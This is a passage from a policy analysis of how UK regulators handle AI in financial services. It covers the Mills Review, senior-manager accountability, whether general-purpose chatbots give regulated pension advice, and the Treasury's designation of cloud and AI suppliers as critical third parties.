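Rundle's point about accountability is more serious for the Committee's request. The Mills Review left the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, and the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). An executive approving the loan model wants to know whether an independent validation report and monthly monitoring would count as reasonable steps, or whether they must understand the model well enough to challenge it. Examples of good and poor practice can suggest an answer but give no assurance. The FCA has met the deadline and much of the consumer half of the request, but the half about senior managers is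 still incomplete.

### Should AI have rules of its own?

The FCA's main argument for general rules is that they go out of date less quickly. They also avoid the need to define AI. A rule written for AI has to define it, and a lender could then escape the rule by using an older statistical method that treats customers just as badly. The woman with the credit card debt has the same complaint whether the lender used a neural network or a spreadsheet to refuse her.

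The law firm Linklaters adds that AI-specific standards would overlap with the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, and that firms would have to treat even guidelines as rules. A lender might then satisfy an AI checklist and pay less attention to whether its customers were doing well.

Many participants at the Bank of England's roundtables shared this view. They saw no need yet for detailed guidance or prescriptive rules on AI, and preferred supervisors to share good practice they had seen, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. But those participants were banks and insurers with compliance staff, and a small lender might well prefer a checklist. Vague rules can give a large firm an advantage over smaller rivals that can't afford lawyers to interpret them.

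The case for AI-specific rules rests on how AI differs from older tools. A supplier can change a model overnight. Nobody may be able to say exactly why it gave a particular answer, and one fault can affect every customer in the same week, whereas a careless underwriter would harm a few dozen. Regulators could respond with specific duties, such as a compulsory group test for any model that decides who gets credit, or a named executive for AI. The EU has taken this approach in its AI Act, which classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and will require their makers to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

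Specific duties would also be easier to enforce. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA has to show that a firm failed to act to deliver good outcomes, which can take years of argument. A supervisor could establish in an afternoon whether a lender had carried out a compulsory test.

Defenders of the present system can answer that a bank covered by SS1/23 already has to do most of what such rules would require, and that a compulsory test tends to become the only test. If regulators had written one in 2022, it would probably have suited scoring models and been useless for chatbots. This defence is weaker for firms outside SS1/23, because a non-bank lender can use the same kind of model on the same kind of customer with no PRA statement to follow, leaving only the general duties in the FCA's rules to govern how it does so.

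The industry is divided on how much explanation it wants. TheCityUK, which represents financial and related professional firms, told the FCA in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that members wanted it to clarify how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. Some would welcome non-binding worked scenarios. Others wanted the FCA to offer clarification only where it could define a problem and show evidence of it, presumably because they feared that scenarios would come to be treated as rules.

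For models like the one in the loan example, the case for the general approach is stronger, provided that regulators keep publishing and updating detailed examples. Its weakest point is accountability, which the FCA could address by giving one senior manager a prescribed responsibility for AI. That rule would be specific to AI, but it would be short and would not go out of date as the technology changed. The champions allowed for such a step when they accepted that new questions "may warrant a targeted response".

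The approach will be harder to apply to AI agents. In *AI regulation and adoption update*, a briefing for the accountancy firm PwC, Rousseau (2026) judged that the existing regimes may come under pressure as firms adopt more autonomous systems. The loan model makes one kind of decision, and a validator can check it against thousands of past cases before the bank uses it with customers. An agent that compares lenders, fills in forms and moves money can combine those actions in ways nobody has tried, so the bank would have to rely much more on limiting what the agent may do and on stopping it quickly.

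## AI chatbots and the boundary of regulated financial advice

The FCA considers general-purpose AI tools to be outside the regulatory perimeter, so their makers can answer questions about pensions and debts without following the rules that bind a bank. The champions' second recommendation was for the FCA to review the effects of this. Their third was for the industry to develop standard wording that would show customers which AI answers come from regulated firms.

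### Advice, guidance and targeted support

The Treasury's list of regulated activities includes advising on investments, and anyone who does this in the UK by way of business without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime. Broadly, a person advises when they tell an investor or potential investor about the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment, or of using a right that comes with it. A personal pension counts as an investment. Telling someone to "sell your UK fund and buy this global one" is therefore regulated advice, but saying that "shares have usually beaten cash over long periods" is not, because it concerns no particular investment.

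Since 2018, a narrower definition of regulated advice has applied to most authorised firms. They give regulated advice only if they make a personal recommendation, meaning one that they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances. The wider definition still applies to unauthorised companies, so they could in principle be giving regulated advice with an answer that would count only as guidance if a bank gave it.

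Guidance is help that stops short of advice. A firm can explain how pensions are taxed, set out the options or narrow them down, as long as it does not tell the customer which one is right for them. An authorised firm's guidance must be clear, fair and not misleading, and the Consumer Duty applies to its retail business. However, the firm does not have to check that a product suits the individual. Customers can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms for free.

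Targeted support, which began in April 2026, falls between the two. A firm with the right permission sorts its customers into groups with common characteristics and makes a suggestion designed for each group. A pension company might tell customers in their early sixties who are withdrawing 12% of their pension a year that people in their position risk running out of money, and suggest a lower rate. The suggestion must be suitable for the group, and the firm must make clear that it has not assessed the customer individually. These customers can go to the ombudsman too. Targeted support covers pensions and investments, but similar boundary problems arise with debt and mortgages.

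### One pension question, three answers

Suppose a woman of 60 in England earns £30,000 a year and has £80,000 in a personal pension. She needs £20,000 for a new roof. She asks whether she should take out the whole £80,000 and put the rest in a savings account.

A quarter of the pot is tax-free, and the other £60,000 would count as income on top of her salary. At 2026/27 rates she would pay about £19,900 in extra income tax. If she took only the tax-free £20,000 and left the rest invested, she would pay no extra tax this year. Taking everything might still suit someone with expensive debts or a short life expectancy, so a good answer depends on facts she has not mentioned.

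A human adviser must ask about her finances, her aims and how much risk she can bear, and then explain why the recommendation suits her. If the advice was unsuitable, the ombudsman can order the firm to compensate her, up to a limit that is above £400,000 for recent cases. If the firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000. At a fee of 2% of the pot, the advice would cost her £1,600.

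If a bank has limited its chatbot to guidance, the chatbot can explain how pension withdrawals are taxed and give a customer an example. It should not tell the customer what to do, because an answer based on their circumstances would be a personal recommendation. If it wrongly told the customer that their whole pension pot was tax-free, the bank would be responsible, even if another company had built the model. The ombudsman would ask whether the bank had misled the customer and whether they would otherwise have acted differently.

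A general-purpose AI tool may well give her the most useful free answer of the three. If she types in her salary, it can work out the tax and recommend taking only the £20,000. But it may answer without asking about her debts or health, and if it gets the tax wrong, she cannot complain to an ombudsman.

| | Human adviser | Bank chatbot giving guidance | General-purpose AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
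| What she can expect | A personal recommendation | Facts and options | Often a personal answer |
| Main duties | Suitability rules and Consumer Duty | Consumer Duty and clear, fair communication | General consumer law |
| Who is liable | The advice firm | The bank | Uncertain, possibly the tool's maker |
| Redress | Ombudsman, then the compensation scheme if the firm fails | Ombudsman | A court claim |
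| Cost | £1,600 at a 2% fee | Free | Free, or a subscription |

A court claim would be hard to win. She would have to prove that the tool's maker owed her a duty and that its mistake caused her loss, and the maker would point to its warnings against relying on the answers. Her loss would also be too large for the small claims procedure in England, which normally covers claims of up to £10,000. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) accepted that consumer law might provide redress in some cases, but noted the Law Commission's finding that how well that law works for AI can depend on the context.

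### Does a chatbot already give regulated advice?

General-purpose chatbots are outside the FCA's remit, whereas a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it, EconoTimes reported. This distinction by purpose is easy to apply, but it could mean that the FCA regulates an answer from one tool and not an identical answer from another.

Some lawyers think the FCA has the law wrong, or at least has not shown that it is right. One of them, Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors, argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the regulator's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", while accepting that there were real legal complications.

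The law's wording is a good starting point for the critics. The definition of advice covers what someone tells an investor about a particular investment, and it makes no exception for software. A tool that tells the woman to cash in her pension seems to meet that definition in every respect except that it is not a human being.

The FCA's position is easier to defend on the question of who gives the advice. A chatbot's maker does not choose the answer and may never know that the chatbot gave it. The company sells a general assistant, so a court might decide that it is not in the business of advising on investments. Many of these companies are also based abroad, which raises the question of whether the activity takes place in the UK. A court could settle these points, but a test case would take a long time and would settle them only for the facts of that case.

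### Where the 9% and the 26% come from

The champions based their case partly on two figures, both of which need qualification: only around 9% of UK adults receive regulated advice, and around 26% trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice.

Mills used 9% as the share of people who receive advice in a year, taking the figure from the FCA's Financial Lives survey of May 2024, which covers the public. Rees and Dhawan gave the same figure but credited an FCA survey of financial advice firms, published in April 2026. Firms can report how many clients they have, but a survey of firms cannot directly measure what share of adults take advice. The 2026 publication may repeat the Financial Lives figure.

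The other 91% may not all need advice. Someone with £500 in the bank may have no use for an investment adviser, and someone who took advice three years ago may not need it again. A better sign of an advice gap is that 61% of people with at least £10,000 to invest held three-quarters or more of that money in cash. Some of them have good reasons, such as an approaching house purchase, but most probably do not.

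The 26% comes from an online survey that the research company Yonder carried out for Mills between 21 and 29 April 2026. It covered 5,026 people with an everyday bank account, a group that includes 98% of UK adults, with quotas for age, region, internet ability and other characteristics. Of those surveyed, 26% agreed and 36% disagreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information *or* advice. A person could agree because a chatbot had explained compound interest well, but still not trust its advice about a pension. The champions repeated Mills's summary of the result and left out the larger group who disagreed.

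Of the 92% of survey respondents who had done at least one financial task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help. The share was higher for tasks in which a mistake could cost more, at 20% for reviewing investments and 17% for managing debt, compared with 7% for bills and subscriptions.

Only 40% of them knew that they would have no formal route to redress if they acted on a general-purpose tool's financial advice and it went wrong. On 24 July, the FCA also surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. These results do not apply to the whole population, because the FCA chose young people who were already interested in investing.

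### How accurate are the answers?

The lack of redress matters more the more often chatbots are wrong, and the evidence of their mistakes is mostly individual cases. Debt advisers told Mills that they had to persuade some people to take a safer course after a general-purpose tool had given those people incorrect information. Mills linked this to the "continued influence effect", in which false information continues to affect someone's decisions after it has been corrected.

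Such cases show that the harm is real but not how common it is, because people who got good answers have no reason to tell a debt adviser. Tests with set questions are more useful. In November 2025 the consumer group Which? reported asking AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both failed to point out that the allowance was £20,000. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the test is a poor guide to how often the tools of late 2026 give wrong answers.

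The FCA could run a better test. It could write several hundred questions about British pensions, debt and mortgages, leave important facts out of some of them, and have qualified advisers mark the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. Each tool should get every question several times in different words, because its answers can vary. The test should include free versions, since people who cannot afford an adviser may not pay for the best AI model. It should also include answers from human advisers and bank chatbots, because an error rate is hard to interpret without a comparison.

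### What Mills recommended and how the FCA replied

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director who was about to leave the regulator, drew on 140 written submissions as well as the survey, and published seven recommendations on 6 July 2026:

1. Review general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter, and keep watching whether the perimeter still works.
2. Coordinate more closely with other authorities, in Britain and abroad, on AI risks that affect many firms at once.
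3. Monitor how far firms hand decisions to AI, and clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply when they do.
4. Expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess new models itself.
5. Lead work on how AI agents prove their identity and authority, and on who is accountable for what they do.
6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision to find patterns across firms, with people still making the decisions.
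7. Bring organisations together to develop a free, trustworthy AI service that helps people with money.

Mills worded all seven recommendations as things for the FCA to "consider", and the FCA's board and executives decide whether to act on them. On the day of publication, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, called the report "rich, comprehensive" and defended the regulator's existing approach, but did not commit the FCA to any of the recommendations.

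The FCA responded more fully on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by Rusu (2026) at a Bloomberg event. EconoTimes reported her as saying that the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but did not name the seventh. She also asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. She set no deadline, and the FCA has no obvious way to make the makers comply if general-purpose tools are outside its remit.

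### The champions' case

Rees and Dhawan wrote that earlier remedies, including targeted support, had not yet closed the advice gap on any scale. In their account, people are therefore asking general-purpose tools for tips on budgeting, saving and investing, and "cannot access equivalent features from their own banks". The tools' answers can resemble personal advice without having to meet the same standards, and users may not realise this. Regulated firms bear duties and liabilities that the tools' makers avoid, so customers and new ideas may move to the less protected part of the market.

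The champions wanted the FCA's review to cover competition as well as consumers, to weigh the tools' benefits against their risks, and to avoid holding back useful innovation. They also hoped the review would let "trusted institutions" offer AI advice more widely, with people handling complicated cases.

The common wording is a smaller step. The champions did not draft any, but a bank might put this above its chatbot's answers:

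> This is general guidance from a bank regulated by the FCA. It is not advice about what is right for you. If it is wrong and you lose money, you may be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The second sentence of the notice is as important as the first, because a label with only the word "regulated" could lead the woman with the pension to think the bank had checked whether the answer suited her.

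A voluntary scheme run by the financial industry would also label only the safer answers, so a user would have to notice that ChatGPT's answer had no label and know what that meant. Rusu's request to AI companies would deal with this better, because it would put the warning on the riskier answers, where people need it. The two ideas would work best together, with wording that the FCA had tested on the public.

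### Would the banks be the real winners?

Both champions work for banks that could gain from tighter rules on chatbots, so their concern for customers may really be a concern about competition. Regulated firms do have grounds to complain about competition. The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes how a general-purpose tool can narrow someone's options or recommend a course of action without a regulated firm's obligations. Regulated firms told Mills that they could not offer similarly personal support.

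The FCA could make competition fairer by putting more duties on AI companies or by letting banks do more. Pensions and advice businesses have pressed for the second option. In IFA Magazine's *Industry reacts as FCA publishes Mills Review into impact of AI*, one commentator wanted financial institutions "empowered to do more to support consumers". Mills was open to relaxing the limits on individual support later, if AI became more capable and made fewer errors. Banks would benefit from either change, but customers would gain more from letting banks do more if the banks' tools were good and remained subject to the ombudsman.

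New duties could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. Google could afford a compliance department for financial questions, while a small developer with a better tool might have to block such questions. Mills sensibly wanted competition experts on the review team. He also reached the same main recommendation as the champions eight days before they published theirs, after hearing from consumer groups as well as firms. It is therefore hard to dismiss the review as a bankers' idea, though this agreement doesn't show that the review should lead to new restrictions.

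### What people would do without a chatbot

A harder objection is that a free tool with no redress may be better than no help at all. If AI companies faced the same duties as financial advisers, many would probably make their tools refuse questions about pensions. The woman with the leaking roof would then avoid a bad answer, but she might pay £19,900 in tax because nobody had warned her.

The argument depends on whether people would make more mistakes without the chatbot than with it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people are in her position and, with no help, 300 of them would wrongly cash in the whole pension. If all 1,000 follow a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, only 50 make the mistake. Blocking the chatbot would lead to 250 more mistakes and cost people about £5 million in tax.

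Now suppose that without the chatbot they would all have booked a free appointment with Pension Wise, the government-backed guidance service for people aged 50 and over, and that only ten would then have made the mistake. The same chatbot would then cause 40 extra mistakes. A chatbot's effect therefore depends on where its users would otherwise have gone, as well as on its accuracy, so the FCA should ask users in its review what they would have done without it.

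Mills's proposal for a free public service could combine the advantages of both. It would use AI to provide information and guidance from trusted sources, perhaps through the Money and Pensions Service, which already runs Pension Wise. The service would need funding and someone to take responsibility for wrong answers, and Mills left the partners to work out both. People might keep using the chatbots already on their phones, so the review would still be needed even if the public service were good.

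### Do labels change what people do?

Disclosure alone is likely to have little effect. In 2015 FCA researchers found that annual summaries of charges had no effect on how much bank customers paid for overdrafts or whether they switched banks. However, customers who signed up for text alerts and a mobile banking app cut their charges for unarranged overdrafts by 24%. The alerts arrived while customers could still act, whereas a permanent line of small print under a chatbot's answer is more like the annual summary.

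The people who most need the warning may also be the least likely to heed it. Mills classed 7% of consumers as "over-reliant", meaning they have little confidence in using AI but tend to trust its answers. Another 19% are confident users who underestimate the risks. If false information still influences people after a correction, a warning below a confidently worded answer comes too late to prevent that influence.

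A label can still be worthwhile, because most people do not know that they lack protection, and a short sentence could easily tell them. It would work better as a prompt shown when someone is about to make a decision. If a user writes that they are about to cash in a pension, for example, the tool could display a warning that the choice is hard to reverse and link to Pension Wise. The FCA could test this by randomly showing people a prompt, a standard label or nothing, and comparing what they decide. Without such a test, the common wording is a weak substitute for settling who is responsible for the chatbot's answers.

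### Whether the review has begun

In early September 2026, peers pressed the FCA on whether tools like ChatGPT should come under its rules, as Hughes reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (2026). On 10 September the FCA was still considering whether to review the regulatory perimeter, according to Hughes's *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have announced the start of a review, though it may have been working on one internally.

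Rusu's October speech did not clearly settle the matter. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reported her view that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred, which is a good reason for a review. But her response does not commit the FCA to a review unless the perimeter recommendation is among the six that the FCA has taken up.

The deadline is also unclear. In one passage Mills wrote that the FCA should consider conducting the review within three to six months, and in another that it should finish it in that time. Six months from publication is 6 January 2027. The FCA could still start by then, but is very unlikely to complete a thorough study of consumers, competition and the law.

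Mills gave the FCA three options. It could keep the present approach, which would preserve free help but leave users without redress. It could amend its guidance on the perimeter, which needs no new legislation. Clearer guidance might explain when a conversation about pensions becomes advice, but it cannot change what the law means. Finally, the FCA could recommend that the Treasury move the perimeter, which would take longer and could bring AI companies under rules written for financial advisers.

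The Treasury also has a more limited tool, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets it name a specific activity for the FCA to regulate without requiring full authorisation. The FCA could then require any tool that answers questions about cashing in a pension to explain the tax and tell users what protection they have. This would fit the problem better than treating the maker of a general assistant as a financial adviser, and would give AI companies less reason to block the subject altogether.

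The case for going further would become much stronger if financial firms started paying AI companies to send them customers. Mills expected referral deals and paid placement to develop. A tool that recommends a savings account because the bank has paid for the recommendation has a conflict of interest that better accuracy will not remove, and its maker would find it harder to argue that it is not in the financial business.

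## Overseeing the AI and cloud suppliers that banks depend on

Companies that make general-purpose chatbots also sell their models to banks, which often run them on computers rented from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Rees and Dhawan wrote that UK banks had "no viable option" but to rely on a few global providers. In recommendation 4, they asked the Treasury and the regulators to speed up the critical third party regime, assess the key AI and cloud providers, and designate them where appropriate. They published the recommendation on 14 July 2026, the day after the first designations took effect.

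### How much AI comes from outside suppliers

According to the Bank of England, systems from outside suppliers made up 17% of the AI uses that firms reported in the regulators' 2022 survey and a third in the 2024 survey. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) puts the share at 39% in 2026. The share rose faster among systems that firms rated as highly important to their business, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, also gives 53%.

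That figure is easy to misread, because firms rated a much smaller share of their systems as highly important in 2026 (about 7%) than in 2024 (16%). Out of every 100 systems, about six were both highly important and from an outside supplier in 2024, and about four in 2026. Firms still reported more highly important systems in total than in 2024, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by about half or more, although more firms also answered the survey. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so a few firms' buying decisions can move these percentages.

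The surveys may also understate how much banks depend on suppliers. A bank that builds a complaints assistant on a model rented from a supplier may describe the assistant as its own work, even though the assistant would stop working if the model did.

A few suppliers dominate, especially in cloud computing. In 2024, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. 凤凰网 reports that three suppliers had 79% of the relationships for cloud and computing power in 2026. These are shares of relationships, so they do not measure how much work each supplier does or how hard it would be to replace.

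Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In 2026, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own. Most (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Some 40% rated their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

### The test and the procedure

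Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and the number and types of financial firms the supplier serves.

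Suppose forty banks use the same AI model, and it fails for two days. If they use it to draft replies to complaints, they will have a backlog, but the financial system will be in no danger. If they use it to screen payments for fraud and cannot release payments without it, wages and house purchases could fail to go through at all forty banks at once. The model's developer might meet the test in the second case but not in the first.

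HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) describes the usual procedure:

1. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond.
3. The Treasury consults the three regulators, as the Act requires, and anyone else it thinks appropriate.
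4. It weighs the evidence against the statutory test and normally decides within another three months.
5. If it decides to designate, it makes regulations that name the supplier. Parliament does not debate or approve them.

The process should take about six months from the recommendation. The regulators also review the list and can recommend that the Treasury remove a supplier.

The Treasury designates a legal entity, such as Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, and tells the supplier by letter which services it considers material. Readers therefore cannot tell from the regulations alone whether Google's designation covers its Gemini models or only the data centres and software that banks rent.

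### Nine suppliers, but no specialist AI developer

The authorities took a long time to designate the first supplier. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had been watching the risk from shared suppliers since 2017, and in 2021 it concluded that the regulators needed more direct oversight. The regime took effect on 1 January 2025 with no suppliers designated.

An Amazon cloud failure in October 2025 caused the kind of disruption the regime was meant to address. Financial Institutions News reported that the outage, which Amazon blamed on faults at its data centre hub in northern Virginia, restricted access to online services at Lloyds, where Dhawan works, as well as to the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website. MPs on the Treasury Committee asked officials why designation was taking so long. Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties'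 under FSMA 2023* (2025) reported that Lucy Rigby told the MPs on 4 November 2025 that she expected the first designation within a year.

The Committee then called for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its initial decisions "by the end of this year", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Committee, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia".

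On 10 July, more than five months ahead of its own timetable, the Treasury announced four designations in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The designations took effect on 13 July and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, each through one named subsidiary. The champions can claim little credit for this round, because if the procedure took its usual six months, it began around January, when Rigby had only just appointed them.

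The Treasury designated a second round of companies on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. They were BlackRock, Bloomberg, and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight's article on the survey, published eight days later, mentions only the four July designations, but there is little reason to doubt the earlier report, which includes comments from all five companies.

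That brings the total to nine. Google and some of the others make AI models, but the list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which specialise in them. The Treasury has therefore done what the MPs asked on cloud computing, but on AI only as far as the cloud companies' designations cover the models they sell. Hillier welcomed the July decisions, and HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes her as saying that the government might eventually need to consider "designating specific AI firms".

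It made sense to start with the cloud because it was the most concentrated market in 2024, and a cloud failure can stop an AI model along with everything else a bank runs there. The Treasury also told MPs that it wanted only "a small number" of designations, whereas the European Union named 19 suppliers in its first round under a similar law. Designating every popular model developer would take up supervisors' time with services that banks could manage without for a week.

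But the case for designating a specialist developer will become stronger if more banks use the same model for payments or fraud checks. From 18 March 2027, firms must give the regulators more detailed information about the suppliers they rely on, which should show where firms rely on the same model. Because the procedure is slow, the Treasury is unlikely to designate a developer before late 2027 if the regulators wait for those reports before recommending one.

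The Act's wording could also cause difficulty, because a critical third party must provide services to financial firms. A bank that uses a developer's model through Amazon's cloud may be a customer of Amazon alone, so the developer could argue that it provides no service to the bank. The Treasury could reply that the law should apply to whoever really runs the service, but it would be better to settle the point before an emergency.

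### Duties and powers after designation

A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares them to the high-level principles for regulated firms. Five apply only to the services that matter to the whole financial system, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties*. The sixth, which requires openness with the regulators, applies to everything the supplier does.

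The supplier also has to test how it would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents in stages and assess its own compliance, according to Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. It must keep the banks that use it informed, especially during an incident. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that the regulators will hold annual review meetings with suppliers. In an outage like Amazon's, these measures could lead to a better rehearsed recovery and get information to Lloyds faster, though testing cannot rule out another failure.

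The law gives the regulators strong powers. They can demand documents, commission an expert report, open an investigation and, with a warrant, enter premises. They can order a supplier to do something or stop doing it, immediately if necessary. If the supplier breaks a requirement, they can criticise it publicly, or restrict or ban its business with financial firms. The Act's chapter on critical third parties does not include a power to fine suppliers.

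The ban is the weakest threat against the most important suppliers. A regulator may use it only if this would not threaten financial stability, but suppliers are designated because losing them could threaten that stability. Amazon knows that no regulator could order British banks to leave its cloud at a week's notice. A ban on new contracts, or a condition attached to one service, would be a more credible threat.

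A bank that loses money because a designated supplier broke the regulators' rules has to rely on its contract for compensation, because the Act excludes the usual right to sue for damages over such a breach. In its letter to MPs, the Treasury wrote that designation implied no judgement on how secure or reliable a supplier's services were, and that firms remained accountable for the risks of using them.

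On 24 November the regulators began consulting on how to recover the cost of this supervision, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They asked suppliers that are designated, or expect to be, for data on their income from systemic services. This suggests that fees would be linked to that income, and suppliers with few competitors could pass them on to banks.

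### When a foreign government withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A British firm that relied on either model would have been without it for 19 days.

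How badly this affected a firm would depend on what it used the model for. A bank whose programmers used it to write code could give them an older model and accept slower work, but one that had built a service for customers around it would need a replacement its validators had already tested, or enough staff to do the work by hand.

Designating Anthropic would not have kept the models available. The regulators' power of direction is so wide that they could, in theory, have ordered Anthropic to keep serving British banks once it was designated, but the company would have had to break American law to obey. The Act protects suppliers from claims for damages when they follow a direction meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, but it cannot protect them from penalties in the United States.

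Designation could have helped banks prepare to lose the two models, although they would still have lost them. The regulators could have asked which British services depended on the models and made the developer rehearse a sudden withdrawal with its customers. After the order, they could have insisted on prompt information about what would stop and when.

Anthropic's Mythos model had raised a different problem two months earlier. Experts thought its coding ability could help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". This threatened British banks whether or not they bought anything from Anthropic, because criminals with a similar tool could attack any bank with weak software.

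A bank with access to such a model can find and fix flaws in its own systems before an attacker finds them, while a bank without it has to use weaker tools or wait for its suppliers to issue fixes. The developer normally decides which customers get access and when, within the limits of its own country's law. Britain can ask for early access for its banks, but the critical third party regime gives it no power over a developer the Treasury has not designated.

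The regime could still reduce the damage from Mythos-like tools, because regulators can now question cloud companies about how quickly they find and fix flaws in software that many banks share. In July the Financial Policy Committee cited advances in frontier AI as a reason to get the regime working.

### Comparing the remedies

For the wider economy, Rees and Dhawan wanted ministers to consider making it easier to switch suppliers, improving access to computing capacity and agreeing AI trade partnerships with friendly countries. These remedies address different failures, so the choice between them depends on which failure a bank or minister fears most. Apart from the Treasury's six months, the times and costs below are rough judgements.

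| Remedy | Failure it addresses best | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Poor resilience at a supplier that many firms share | Supervision and compliance, with fees under consultation | About six months after a recommendation | Cannot overrule a foreign government |
| Portability between suppliers | Failure or withdrawal of one supplier | Each bank pays to build and test a backup | Months for one service, longer for core systems | Useless if the backup fails for the same reason |
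| Domestic computing capacity | Loss of access to foreign data centres | Hundreds of millions of pounds or more | Years | Needs a good model to run on it |
| Trade agreements | A cut-off by a friendly government | Little money, but perhaps concessions elsewhere | Months to years | Governments keep exceptions for national security |

Portability would have helped British firms most in June. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer 10,000 customer messages a day, and its staff could answer only 4,000 themselves. After 19 days without the model, it would have 114,000 unanswered messages. If it could switch to a tested backup within two days, it would have at most 12,000. To keep that option, the bank has to adapt its instructions and safeguards to the second model, check the answers, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

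The backup also must not be vulnerable to the same disruptions as the main model. Both will stop if they run on the same cloud and it fails. If both are American, they may be subject to the same export controls, and Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. A bank can avoid a remote shutdown by running its own copy of a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. That model may give worse answers, but it might be good enough for sorting customer messages.

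Suppliers have little reason to make it easy for banks to leave. techUK's November paper on sovereignty also covers supplier choice and flexible procurement, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). A bank can negotiate for notice of changes and help with moving its data, but a small lender has little bargaining power with Microsoft. The regulators could use their powers over designated suppliers to support such terms, since a bank that can realistically switch suppliers is more resilient.

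Domestic computing capacity, often presented as the fullest answer to foreign dependence, would help if a bank lost access to foreign-owned data centres. But in June the problem was the models, and a British data centre with spare chips could not have replaced them without another model to run. The chips also usually come from abroad. Even the model Starling is training on a British company's infrastructure depends on Nvidia.

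The champions accepted that more domestic capacity should give firms an extra choice without restricting their use of foreign technology. They did not estimate how much capacity the financial sector would need in an emergency. Ministers could estimate this by asking which AI services banks could not suspend for a few weeks, and how much computing power those services need. The amount might be quite small, because payments and fraud checks matter far more in a crisis than marketing or meeting notes.

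They also suggested incentives for financial firms to use young British AI companies. That would spread the risk among more suppliers and might help some of them grow. But a start-up is more likely than Microsoft to run out of money, so a bank could avoid a small risk of being cut off for political reasons but take on a larger risk that its supplier goes out of business. The bank could limit the damage by using a start-up's system only for less important work, or by insisting on the right to take over the code if the start-up fails.

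A trade agreement is the only one of the four remedies meant to prevent a foreign government's order rather than deal with its effects. Britain might ask the United States to exempt British banks or give them a month's notice, which could allow a bank with a partly tested backup to finish testing it. But export controls usually rest on national security, where governments are least willing to bind themselves, so banks should keep their backups even if ministers sign an agreement.

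For most banks, the best use of money now is to make their few essential AI services portable, while the Treasury and the regulators concentrate on the suppliers that banks cannot realistically leave. Building domestic AI and cloud capacity is easier to justify as a long-term investment for the whole economy than as protection for finance alone.

### The proposed AI Risk and Resilience Taskforce

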